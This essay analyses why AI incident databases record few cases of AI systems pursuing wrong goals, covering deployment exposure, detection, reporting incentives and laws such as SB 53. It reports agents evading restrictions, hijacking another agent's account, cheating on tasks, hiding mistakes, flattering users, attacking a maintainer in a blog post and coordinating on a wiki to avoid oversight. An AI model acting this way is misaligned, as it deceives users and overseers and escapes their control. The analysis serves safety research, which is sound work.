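METR's time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent runs, so METR explicitly rejects the common reading of a 16-hour horizon as 16 hours of working alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent could therefore finish two hours' worth of human work during a supervisor's lunch break, which matters a good deal for the condition about time.

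The people who deploy an agent set its autonomy by deciding how long it runs, whether it must ask for approval and which accounts it can use. The same model can run in a chat window, where a person reads every answer, or in a coding tool that can change a company's live systems overnight. Its skill is the same in both, but it has relevant exposure only in the coding tool.

Ezell and colleagues list excessive tool access, meaning more tools than the task requires, among the causes of agent incidents. They also mention an agent that had remote-login access to a user's computer and made it unusable through unintended changes. Without that access, the same mistakes would only have produced bad suggestions.

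A long horizon still matters to the risk from wrong goals, because many harmful projects take a series of steps that depend on each other. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in horizons largely to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. An agent with a wrong goal would also need both to get around obstacles, so an agent that gives up at the first error message is fairly safe even if its goal is bad.

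Pursuing some wrong goals can cause harm without any long projects. METR points out that solving a thousand separate one-hour problems is not the same as completing a thousand-hour task. But a recommender system, which chooses one item at a time, can still do harm by making millions of slightly bad choices. Recommenders therefore had a narrow kind of opportunity to cause harm through a wrong goal long before language-model agents did.

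### Why most years add so little

Suppose a harmful project takes at least an hour of skilled work. By METR's estimates, no public language model could complete such a project half the time until early 2025. That was almost seven years after the crash in Tempe, and the arrest of Williams and the Air Canada dispute both happened in between. The one-hour threshold is arbitrary, but moving it doesn't change much. If the project took only ten minutes, GPT-4 would still have been too weak for it in 2023.

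Measurement errors don't change the conclusion about the early years either. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, found that a systematic error in the human times could move individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An upward shift of that size would put GPT-4 at about eight minutes. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

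The early growth may even have meant less than it appears to. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly any harder for AI systems than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Most of the difficult progress came at the end of the series, when the record already held many hundreds of incidents.

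Most AI systems also got the access they would need to act on a wrong goal only recently. The language models of 2023 mostly answered questions from people who then decided what to do. The AI Incident Database's category for AI pursuing its own goals refers to capabilities such as manipulation, deception and situational awareness, which a system might use to seek power, so a perception system from 2018 could hardly have qualified, however badly its training had gone. Driving systems and recommenders are exceptions, so relevant exposure was not zero. But exposure to systems that pursue open-ended goals over many steps was close to zero until about 2025.

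### Simple systems can have wrong goals too

One objection is that even a simple agent can learn a wrong goal. The agent in CoinRun did, and it was far simpler than GPT-4. If training often produces wrong goals, ordinary products should have them too, and people should notice some of them even when they do no damage. For example, a cleaning robot might keep returning to a spotless corner because that corner was always dirty in training. Weak skills and limited access would keep the robot from hurting anyone, but they don't explain why nobody notices this behavior.

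People may well notice the cleaning robot's wrong goal, but it wouldn't appear in an incident database, because an event has to involve actual or threatened harm to qualify. It would appear in a product review, if anywhere. Filtering out harmless cases removes very few of the competence failures that anyone worries about, but it could remove nearly every goal failure of a weak system.

Examples of wrong goals do exist outside the databases. METR uses language models, keywords and human reviewers to search its test runs for reward hacking, and rescores runs where necessary. The cheating has no other effect. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues report that OpenAI hypothesized the cause was a set of changes meant partly to make better use of user feedback. People tend to reward answers that agree with them, so a model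 can learn to aim for agreement.

But if harmless goal failures never enter the databases, the databases can't show whether such failures are common or rare. Anyone who thinks wrong goals are widespread needs evidence from test logs, developers' reports and ordinary products. Experiments on laboratory agents provide only a little evidence of how often wrong goals arise, because researchers chose training conditions that made the mistake likely, and commercial training data are usually more varied than a game in which the coin is always in the same place.

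The objection therefore still has some force. With millions of systems deployed, some wrong goals in simple systems should have caused minor harm and been recorded. Biased hiring models and click-driven recommenders may be such cases, classified as discrimination or toxicity. But if someone showed that simple products almost never learn wrong goals under realistic training, limited capability would no longer be a good explanation for the missing incidents.

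### What should happen as agents improve

If harmful goal failures are scarce mainly because exposure is low, more should appear as agents get more time and access. The expected number is roughly the amount of relevant exposure times the failure rate per unit of exposure. If the rate were one in 10,000 sessions, a year with 1,000 relevant sessions would produce 0.1 failures on average, so an empty record would be unsurprising. A year with a million relevant sessions would produce about 100.

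The failures should also appear first among coding and research agents, because AI is most skilled at that work and companies give those agents real tools. Agents that act without approval should account for more of the failures than agents whose every step a person checks. AI companies are likely to see some of the failures, since they use agents so heavily. OpenAI puts the median researcher's daily agent use in October 2026 at $2,400 at list prices, up 62% in a month. Spending is a crude proxy for relevant exposure because it includes tightly supervised work, but relevant exposure is unlikely to have stayed flat while spending rose that fast.

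To confirm the prediction, the number of harmful goal failures has to rise where exposure does, and the ratio of goal failures to competence failures has to rise too. The ratio alone is not enough because better models make fewer mistakes on a given task, so it could rise even if goal failures stayed just as rare.

The prediction would fail if training nearly always produces the intended goals, because more autonomous agents would then mainly bring bigger versions of familiar mistakes, such as deleted databases and misread instructions. The agent incidents of 2025 and 2026 are the first that can properly test this. For the test to be fair, investigators need to decide beforehand what counts as enough skill, access and time. Otherwise, defenders of the exposure explanation could respond to every year without harm from wrong goals by saying that the agents still weren't capable enough.

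## Are errors easier to notice than wrong goals?

Even when an AI system has enough skill, access and time to do harm, the harm won't appear in an incident database if nobody notices it. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that an Australian gym member's personal AI agent, OpenClaw, removed another member from the waiting list for a popular morning class, which got its user a place, apparently without the user's knowledge. The user had wanted a place and got one, so nothing looked wrong. If the agent had booked the evening class by mistake, the user would have noticed on reading the confirmation.

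### How a wrong goal can pass for good work

People mostly check the output they asked for. The accounts agent described earlier lowers the monthly total by pushing invoices into the next month. If it instead made an ordinary error and entered a $19,000 invoice as $1,900, the books would no longer match the bank statement, and whoever reconciles them would probably find out why. When the agent delays invoices, the books balance and the total is what the manager hoped for. The harm falls on suppliers, who wait longer for their money and, if they complain, do so to a different department. Any single late payment looks like a slip, so to trace the problem to a wrong goal, someone has to connect several late payments, discover that the agent caused them, and then see that it did so in months when spending was high.

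Training tends to make wrong goals harder to see. Developers train a system to score well on some measure and correct the faults they notice. This usually removes wrong goals that lower the score, so the ones that survive are mostly those that score as well as the right goal. Testing the finished system with a similar measure won't reveal them either. Ordinary errors are easier to detect because a missing skill normally lowers the score.

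Some wrong goals are still easy to notice. Anyone watching the CoinRun agent run past the coin could tell that something had gone wrong, because its failure spoiled the result the researchers were measuring. A wrong goal is harder to notice than an error when the goal leaves the checked result intact.

### Errors that nobody sees

Many errors go unnoticed too. Someone who doesn't get a loan because a model misread their income may never find out why. And when an error does reach a database, the entry often leaves out the less visible failures behind it. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) matched 214 workplace incidents from the AIID to specific job tasks and asked workers what kind of AI system they would want for those tasks. They then had a language model judge whether each incident would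 still have happened with that kind of system. They attributed about 83% of the incidents to a mismatch, such as a basic system where workers wanted a precise one. That percentage is only a rough guide, because it rests on a language model's answers to what-if questions. But a tool too crude for its job presumably makes many small errors for every one that ends up in the news.

What matters, then, is the detection ratio: the chance that a database records a goal failure as a goal failure, divided by the chance that it records a competence failure as a competence failure. If $G$ and $C$ are the true numbers of goal failures and competence failures, and $d_G$ and $d_C$ are the chances of recording each kind correctly, then on average

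$$\frac{\text{recorded goal failures}}{\text{recorded competence failures}} \approx \frac{G}{C} \times \frac{d_G}{d_C}.$$

The AIID's labels suggest between 3 and 30 competence failures for each goal failure, depending on how one classifies biased and toxic systems. If the two kinds were equally common, a goal failure would have to be between 1/3 and 1/30 as likely to be detected as a competence failure to produce that record.

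A ratio of 1/30 is less extreme than it sounds, because a failure has to pass through several stages to enter the record correctly. Somebody must notice it, work out what kind of failure it was, and make it public. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people notice 60% of competence failures and correctly identify 80% of those, while they notice 20% of goal failures and correctly identify 20% of those. Then 48% of competence failures get through the first two stages but only 4% of goal failures do, which gives a detection ratio of 1/12 if both kinds are equally likely to become public after that. Goal failures may be more likely to become public, since an AI that defied its owner makes a better news story than one that misread a form, and that would raise the ratio.

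### The sycophantic update

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 had a wrong goal but passed its tests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. This was a goal failure by the capability test, because a more capable model with the same aim would have been better at telling people what they wanted to hear. It was closer to reward hacking than to goal misgeneralization, because OpenAI had changed the reward itself by adding a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

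Before the release, OpenAI ran the model on its standard test sets, including tests of behavior, and the results generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. But no test in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI decided that the positive results outweighed the testers' impressions.

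OpenAI judges A/B tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The training had just rewarded the model for thumbs-up ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well in both the training and the A/B test. Testing it on ten times as many users would have measured more precisely how much people liked it, but OpenAI would have been no closer to finding the problem.

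The public quickly noticed the model's flattery. OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday the company could tell that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to make it flatter users less. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) covered the withdrawal, and the programmer and blogger Simon Willison wrote on April 30 that several journalists had already contacted him about the story (Willison, 2025).

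So a goal failure that the company's tests had missed lasted less than a week in public. That counts against the idea that wrong goals stay hidden, but this failure was unusually easy to notice. The change came almost overnight, so users could compare the new replies with those of the week before, and anyone could see the flattery in the text. It would be harder to notice a model becoming slightly more agreeable with each update, or slanting its advice on subjects its users couldn't judge. OpenAI says it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while before this update, so a milder form may have existed for some time without leading to a withdrawal.

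### Harm without an event

Recommender systems choose which posts, videos or products to show people, and companies often train them to maximize engagement, such as clicks and viewing time. Any harm they do is usually spread thinly over very many people. Suppose a video app's recommender keeps some of its 10 million users up at night, and the share who sleep badly rises from 10% to 10.5%. That is 50,000 more people, but they are scattered among 1,050,000 bad sleepers, none of whom can tell whether the app is to blame. They have nothing to report to an incident database. The company would see viewing time go up, but even an investigator with full access to the logs would find no moment at which the harm occurred.

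Harm of this kind shows up only when someone compares groups or versions of the system. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the posts that Twitter's engagement-based ranking chose for people with the posts they would have seen in chronological order. The ranking favored emotionally charged posts that were hostile to the other political side, and users did not prefer the political posts it picked for them. An editor looking at any one of those posts would have seen only ordinary online rudeness.

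Engagement-driven recommenders should not all be counted as hidden goal failures, though. If a company wants engagement and gets it, the system works as designed. The case for a goal failure is stronger if the developers chose engagement as a proxy for what users value, and the system found ways to increase engagement without providing more of what users value. Outsiders often have trouble telling which of these happened.

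### A search for a planted objective

GPT-4o's flattery was easy to see in its replies. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could find a wrong goal that a model had learned to conceal. They invented 52 quirks of reward models, the automatic graders that score a language model's replies during training. One quirk was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers trained a language model on made-up documents describing the quirks, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited others that it had only read about, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing the graders. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this aim.

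Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model, without knowing what the researchers had planted. Three teams had access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) and its training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included searching the training data, writing prompts that got around the model's secrecy, and using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, did not find the objective.

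One team's failure is weak evidence, and the team might have failed for reasons other than its access. The exercise was also artificial in ways that could have made the goal easier or harder to find. The training data contained documents describing the quirks, which a naturally acquired wrong goal would not leave behind. But the model had also been trained to hide its objective, and most models have not.

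Still, ordinary users are worse off than the fourth team, because they don't know there is something to find. A user who asked this model for a recipe and found chocolate where it didn't belong would conclude that the model was bad at recipes. Another might notice an odd habit in its code and call it a bug. People can see the individual oddities from outside, but the objective that connects them is much harder to see. Any oddities that reached an incident database would probably be recorded as unrelated small errors, which would slightly increase the count of competence failures.

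### The transcripts from X

If conventional databases miss wrong goals, researchers can look for them where users complain. Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, searched the social network X for posts containing screenshots of AI conversations or links to them. They collected 3,391,950 posts from between October 2025 and March 2026. A cheap language model, instructed to keep doubtful posts, screened these for signs of scheming, and 183,420 passed. At this stage they were only posts that might describe something relevant, although the study's abstract calls them transcripts.

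A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored each remaining post from 0 to 9 for how strong and credible its evidence was. The researchers kept the 895 posts that scored 5 or more and merged reports of the same event, which left 698 "scheming-related incidents".

The term "related" is broad. Scheming combines an unintended goal (which the study calls misalignment) with concealment (covertness), but either one is enough under the scoring instructions.

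| Score | What the instructions require | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Clear evidence of misalignment, covertness or both, but partial, minor or of doubtful credibility | 516 |
| 6 | Strong, credible evidence of behavior that is limited in scope or severity | 152 |
| 7 | Strong, verifiable evidence of significant misalignment or notable covertness | 29 |
| 8 | As for 7, but more severe, more clearly strategic, or both misaligned and covert | 1 |
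| 9 | Unambiguous evidence of serious behavior that is clearly strategic and clearly covert | 0 |

Almost three quarters of the 698 incidents got the lowest score that counted, and only 30 scored 7 or more. None scored 9, the only score that always requires covertness. Some may still have been scheming, because the score depends on the quality of the evidence as well as on the behavior, and a real case with a blurry screenshot would score low. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think some cases meet the strict definition, mostly ones in which agents deceived people about their work, but they give no count and say it is hard to be sure about any single incident.

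In the incident that scored 8, an AI agent submitted code to matplotlib, a popular tool for drawing graphs, and a maintainer named Scott Shambaugh rejected it. The agent then wrote and published a blog post accusing him of gatekeeping and prejudice. Its owner later released the agent's instructions, which did not appear designed to provoke anything like this. That makes the incident a good candidate for a goal failure, but it was not especially covert, because the post was public.

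### Objections to the transcript study

The most serious difficulty is that a malfunction can look like intent. In one of the study's cases, Google's coding tool Antigravity misunderstood an instruction to clear a cache and deleted everything on the user's D: drive, which, as described, is a competence failure. Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede that limited capability could also explain many of the more severe harms, including deleted databases and a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business.

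Other cases are harder to explain as confusion. One agent, restricted to making plans, reportedly launched a second agent that had permission to edit files. Another lost its access to the chat service Discord and took over a different agent's account to keep posting. Both found a way around a restriction, which takes some competence. These two cases apparently did little damage, while the more harmful ones often look like mistakes. A database limited to events with substantial harm would therefore contain mostly mistakes.

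The scoring model cannot establish which cases were errors and which came from wrong goals. On a sample of 52 posts, two human reviewers agreed at 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and the model agreed with their consensus at 0.77, so it scores posts about as well as the reviewers do. But the reviewers also had only the posts to go on, so their agreement doesn't establish what happened inside the agent.

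The posts are self-selected too. People on X are more likely than most to work in technology, and they tend to share dramatic incidents. Developers at companies with confidentiality rules may not be able to share anything. More importantly for the detection ratio, users could post only about behavior they had noticed. The collection includes an agent that pretended for seven hours to be a different AI model and then confessed. If another agent kept up a similar pretense successfully, its user would not have known to post about it.

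Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold during the study, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Posts that passed the first screening grew only 1.7-fold, and posts that were generally negative about AI grew 1.3-fold, so more talk about AI doesn't fully explain the rise. But the study has no count of how many times people used agents in those months. If agents caused 65 incidents in a million sessions in October and people ran 4.9 million sessions in the final month, the same failure rate would produce about 319 incidents. Such growth in use is plausible, because OpenClaw and several more capable coding models came out during the study. The researchers acknowledge that wider use or changes in reporting could account for the increase.

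The count also has some errors. Five of the 698 incidents concern Replit, and according to the study's own descriptions, two of those both describe the deletion of the database of executives in July 2025, three months before the study's period began. Two more appear to describe a single wiped codebase. The monthly figures therefore partly reflect when people posted about incidents rather than when the incidents happened, although a few duplicates could not produce a fivefold rise.

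The study does not give us the detection ratio. It found that the AIID had captured only a small fraction of these incidents, which shows that scheming-related behavior often goes unrecorded. But the AIID presumably also misses most of the everyday errors that people post about. The study excluded those errors and instructed its scoring model to treat doubtful cases as mundane errors. Estimating the ratio would require running the same search for ordinary errors and comparing the share of each group that had reached the database.

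### Later counts

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience has continued the work as the Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Eastern Eye reports that the observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June, and more than 1,600 so far in 2026. Software developers using AI at work posted most of them. Digital Trends' *A new watchdog is tracking when AI goes rogue* (2026) gives the same figures and reports that the observatory considers them an underestimate because it sees only what people post on X.

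The July figure looks less dramatic beside the earlier study. If July had a little over 300 incidents and June about half that, June was well below the 319 incidents of the month ending March 12, and July only returned to roughly the March level. The 2026 average of 200 to 230 a month is also below the March figure. Assuming the observatory didn't change its methods, reports did not keep growing at anything near their winter pace. Agents may have become better behaved per hour of use, or people may have tired of posting about them.

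How other monitors record these reports also affects the count. The OECD's incident monitor, which works from news articles, covers all of July's 300 or more incidents in one entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), so anyone counting entries would count them as a single incident.

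## Who reports AI incidents, and what gets left out?

An event enters an incident database through five steps: someone notices it, someone tells others, a journalist or volunteer writes it up, an editor accepts it, and a person or language model labels it. A slight bias toward one kind of failure at each step can compound into a large one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a competence failure is 1.5 times as likely as a goal failure to get through each step. A competence failure is then $1.5^5$, or about 7.6, times as likely to enter the record under the right label. But if goal failures are instead three times as likely to be written up, the overall ratio falls to $1.5^4/3$, or about 1.7.

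### From event to label

Competence failures are usually easier to notice, because an error tends to spoil the result that people check. Developers have logs that users lack, but the logs only help if someone reads them. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test sessions after an agent running on OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic found that Claude models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests that had mistakenly given them access to the open internet. But it overlooked a set of sessions containing a fourth incident, from January, which it didn't find until August.

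For *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), two researchers coded 202 privacy and ethics incidents from 2023 and 2024 in the AIAAIC repository and noted who first made each one public. Victims and members of the public were the largest group. Journalists, authorities and outside researchers formed another group. AI developers and the organizations that used the systems each disclosed less than 5% of the incidents. Whistleblowers and well-meaning hackers together disclosed five.

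This matters because victims and developers know different things. In one of the 202 incidents, a face-recognition system mistook a woman for a banned shoplifter, and staff made her leave the store although she had shown three forms of photo identification. She knew at once that the system was wrong, but she had no way to tell whether it had learned a bad target, because the developer holds the training data, logs and reasoning records that would show this. Developers are therefore best placed to recognize a goal failure, but they are among those who disclose least, and victims will tend to describe the error they saw.

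The 5% figure may not apply to AI agents. The study selected 202 incidents labeled as privacy or ethics issues, many of them deepfakes, and traced only 25 to technical causes. It also drew on a repository of public reports, so it could not include incidents that developers reported only to their customers or a regulator.

A larger study supports the same conclusion, though it measures something narrower. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 incidents with companies' filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Companies had reported 33 of the incidents (1.7%) in those filings. The study did not count disclosures made elsewhere, such as in blog posts. It also leaves out private companies such as OpenAI, which its data link to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

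Journalists then choose which events to write up. Large technology companies were the developer or deployer in 35% of the incidents examined in *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). This probably reflects both the companies' size and the news value of a famous name. In another 9.4%, nobody knew who had developed or deployed the system. One of those was a phone scam in which the caller imitated the voice of the victims' son. Investigators can't ask an unknown developer for logs, so if a case like this involved a wrong goal, that would be very hard to establish.

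The editors who accept or reject entries mostly work from public material. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), Paeth, Atherton and colleagues explain that editors cannot get some facts about an incident, and that others are lost for good, for example when nobody kept the logs. Even the claim that the AI system caused the harm depends on what would have happened without it. An editor can accept an entry without settling any of this, because the AIID requires only an *alleged* harm.

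Whoever labels an incident has to record something about its cause. Paeth and colleagues report that annotators kept disagreeing even after repeated work on the definitions, partly because their personal and cultural experiences differed. One of the AI Incident Database's taxonomies lets annotators mark a technical cause as "known" or "potential", but a scheme that allows only one label per incident doesn't record that uncertainty.

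### Entry rules

The AIID counts near misses as well as harms, and has an entry for Uber's test cars running red lights, for example. The editors file a case as an "issue" rather than an incident if the harm has not yet occurred or been detected. A wrong goal that a developer finds and removes before release is at most an issue, and the public usually never hears of it.

Only 22 of the 988 incidents with MIT labels arose before a system's release, but developers look for goal failures mainly during training and testing. They also catch many ordinary bugs then, and those don't enter the AIID either. Leaving out these pre-release findings still seems to exclude a larger share of goal failures than of ordinary errors, because users keep finding ordinary errors after release but seldom have the access needed to identify a wrong goal.

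*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) uses a different entry rule and gives almost the opposite picture. It covers 18 incidents in which AI agents broke rules or constraints between February and September 2026. Each incident needed a primary source, such as a developer's disclosure or a government report, and the collection excludes misuse and anything known only from the press. Only one of the 18 involved a deployed system, the agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer in a blog post. In a more typical case, copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote notes during training telling their later selves to conceal mistakes. In one note, a copy proposed inventing historical data. A monitor that checked 20% of samples caught the behavior six weeks later. This is a good candidate for a goal failure, but it harmed nobody outside OpenAI.

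So almost all the incidents in the AIID come from after release, while Lemieux and Abouzeid's collection comes almost entirely from before it. Combining them would not give the true ratio of goal failures to competence failures. Lemieux and Abouzeid say that their cases depend on what companies chose to disclose, and they quote OpenAI's warning that its reports don't reflect how often misalignment occurs.

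The AIID's way of counting also hides competence failures. Paeth and colleagues describe a proposal to treat repeated failures as "variants" of a known incident if they share its causes, type of harm and AI system. If a chatbot gives 5,000 people bad medical advice for the same reason, the database might gain only one incident. Goal failures can repeat too, as they did with every user the flattering version of GPT-4o reached. But everyday errors probably make up most of what grouping removes, so competence failures may be an even larger share of events than of database entries.

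### What companies gain by silence

In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI agents had turned DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers, into a message board. NDTV carried the story as *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*. Starting in May, the agents made more than 15,000 edits, in which they shared ways to cheat on tasks, get around OpenAI's restrictions and hide their behavior. Two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found the edits in late August while searching the internet for unauthorized agent activity.

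Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had already known for weeks. Four people said that others inside the company, including legal advisers, had resisted efforts to investigate such activity more widely. OpenAI called the claim about its legal team false. The day after the story appeared, the company acknowledged that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards, according to LBC's *Swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked wiki sites to use as messaging boards*. OpenAI also said that it needed to expand its practices for disclosing misalignment, and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment found in training, testing or use.

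The episode shows that a company can know of a likely goal failure and leave it out of the public record, at least for a time. We can't conclude from this that companies hide goal failures more than other failures, because a developer also has little reason to announce an ordinary bug that no customer has noticed, and nobody knows how many of those go unreported.

When a company discloses an incident, it has a reason to prefer an operational explanation. Engineers can fix a badly configured test environment in a day, and the mistake is little evidence about the product customers use. A wrong goal raises the questions of what else the training produced and whether every copy of the model has the same goal. Anthropic, for instance, first described its break-ins as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and later revised that account.

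The threat of punishment, such as a fine, may also keep the people who know most about an incident from reporting it voluntarily. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviewed incident reporting in nine industries and found that few systems try both to learn from incidents and to penalize those responsible. US aviation gets around the fear of punishment partly by running at least eight separate voluntary programs for different groups of employees, such as pilots, dispatchers and technicians.

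Companies can also disclose a risk without saying that anything has happened. Allmendinger and colleagues found that filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures (malfunctions, false information and security vulnerabilities). But only 1% of all the incidents led a company to revise its warning to name the product, technology or harm involved. In a January 2026 filing, Meta warned of "prompt injection, errors, and other issues related to AI agents", which could cover either competence failures or failures caused by wrong goals.

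### What laboratories and the press gain by alarm

Other incentives push the count of goal failures up. AI companies regularly publish tests in which their own models behave badly. They may do it to warn others, to show that they test carefully, or because a frightening result also suggests a powerful product. Readers can mistake these test results for incidents. Wei and Heim's list of recent "high-profile cases of harm" from AI includes a $25.6 million scam, a company's deleted code, and a demonstration that models are capable of blackmail. That demonstration took place in a simulated company and had no victims. Lemieux and Abouzeid add that the rates of bad behavior in such experiments depend on scenarios that researchers kept adjusting against particular models, so they can't be used to estimate rates in ordinary use.

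News outlets like stories about rogue machines. Engadget ran *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum*, Euronews ran *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026), and NDTV also used "rogue" in its headline. Yet the researchers who found the edits had seen only what the agents wrote on the wiki. Engadget quotes them as saying that the agents' private reasoning would probably provide much more evidence about motives. A faulty script that made the same 15,000 edits would presumably have attracted less coverage, and possibly none outside Germany.

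A goal failure may thus be less likely than an error to reach a reporter, but more likely to become a story once it does. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to say which is larger. Still, rogue AI makes an attractive story, so journalists would probably print credible cases if they had plenty of them. That is a reason to doubt that journalists are responsible for the shortage of goal failures in the databases.

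### What the law requires

Reporting laws give companies and editors less discretion over what gets reported, but most categories of reportable incident are defined by harm. If an AI system pursues a wrong goal but causes no visible harm, the law requires a report only in narrow circumstances.

California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. An analysis from the California State Assembly lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require actual harm:

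- death or injury after someone steals, tampers with or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights;
- death or injury after a loss of control over a model;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that comes true.

The remaining kind, which requires no injury, covers a model that uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, unless this happens in a test designed to bring out such behavior. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* gives the further condition that the deception must increase catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* puts the threshold for a catastrophe at fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage.

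Few harmless goal failures would meet these conditions. The flattering GPT-4o update would not, because flattering users doesn't get around a developer's monitoring. An accounts agent that delays invoices might deceive the company using it, but late payments are far less serious than a catastrophe. The German wiki case is less clear. The agents shared ways to evade OpenAI's restrictions, and if the tests they were working on measured technical skill, those tests were not designed to elicit deception. But OpenAI could argue that the messages did not make a catastrophe more likely. The developer makes that judgment first, so a company that regards such an episode as a malfunction would not file a report.

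Still, the law is stricter about deception than about mistakes. Under these definitions, a developer only has to report an ordinary error if it leads to death, injury or catastrophic harm. The filings might therefore contain a higher share of goal failures than the AIID does. However, they go to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the Institute for Law & AI warns that the public may not have access to them.

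New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* lists essentially the same four categories, so here too the developer must report a harmless goal failure if it involves deception of this kind and increases catastrophic risk. Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* contrasts New York's 72-hour deadline with California's 15 days. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours for imminent dangers.

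Both laws also require incident reports to include whether the incident involved internal use of a model, according to the texts published by Counsel Stack and IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. That should help document incidents inside laboratories, which the AIID mostly misses. Members of the public can also file reports, so outsiders like the wiki researchers will be able to report incidents without going to the press.

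The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report "serious incidents" to national authorities, once that duty applies. Paeth and colleagues note that the Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes. A provider therefore doesn't have to report a wrong goal that has caused no such harm, however deceptive the system was. Harm to people's rights can qualify, so a biased hiring model might be reportable whether its bias came from a competence failure or a badly chosen target. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that these reports go to the authorities, not the public.

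### Measuring the missing cases

Medicine has dealt with a similar problem for decades. Doctors can report suspected drug harms to the regulator, but a doctor may be too busy, or may attribute the symptom to the patient's illness. Blaming the illness is like mistaking an AI's wrong goal for a bug, because in both cases someone sees the harm but gets the cause wrong.

Researchers can measure underreporting by searching all the records of a defined group of patients for drug reactions and checking how many reached the regulator. If they find 200 reactions and the regulator received reports of 10, the reporting rate is 5%. Uneven reporting can also make a drug's typical reaction look far more severe than it is. Suppose instead that the regulator received reports of 40 of the 80 severe reactions but only 6 of the 120 mild ones. Severe reactions would then make up 87% of the reports but only 40%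 of the actual reactions.

Reporting gaps can be small. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed, and air traffic staff supplied 7% of the total. Bird strikes are also fairly easy to recognize, and witnesses work in an industry used to filing reports.

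A few sets of AI records could serve the same purpose as the patient files. One is Anthropic's 141,006 test sessions. Another comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, which ran 122 cybersecurity tests in July 2026 and found unsanctioned actions in 10 of them, according to Lemieux and Abouzeid. Researchers could search such a set for both wrong goals and ordinary errors to get the comparison needed for the detection ratio. Sessions from released products would be better for this than tests, since the AIID mainly covers released products.

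Researchers can also estimate a total from the overlap between two lists. If one database holds $n_1$ incidents, another holds $n_2$, and $m$ appear in both, the estimated total is

$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

With 300 incidents in one database, 200 in the other and 60 in both, the estimated total is 1,000, though the two databases together list only 440. But the formula assumes that appearing in one database makes an incident no more likely to appear in the other. AI incident databases draw on much of the same news coverage, which inflates the overlap. If shared sources raised the overlap to 120, the estimate would drop to 500, and half of the incidents would go uncounted. Goal failures that companies keep to themselves would be in neither database, so this method would miss most of them. A search of complete records could find some, if reviewers can recognize a wrong goal when the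 output looks fine.

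## Can the first explanation of an incident be trusted?

Anthropic changed its explanation of the Claude break-ins within six weeks. In July 2026, it blamed the test setup and the models' false beliefs, which would make the incidents competence failures. In September, after examining the same records more closely, it also blamed the models' conduct. By then it had replayed the incidents many times with some of the evidence changed, which amounts to running the belief test on a real case.

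### The July account

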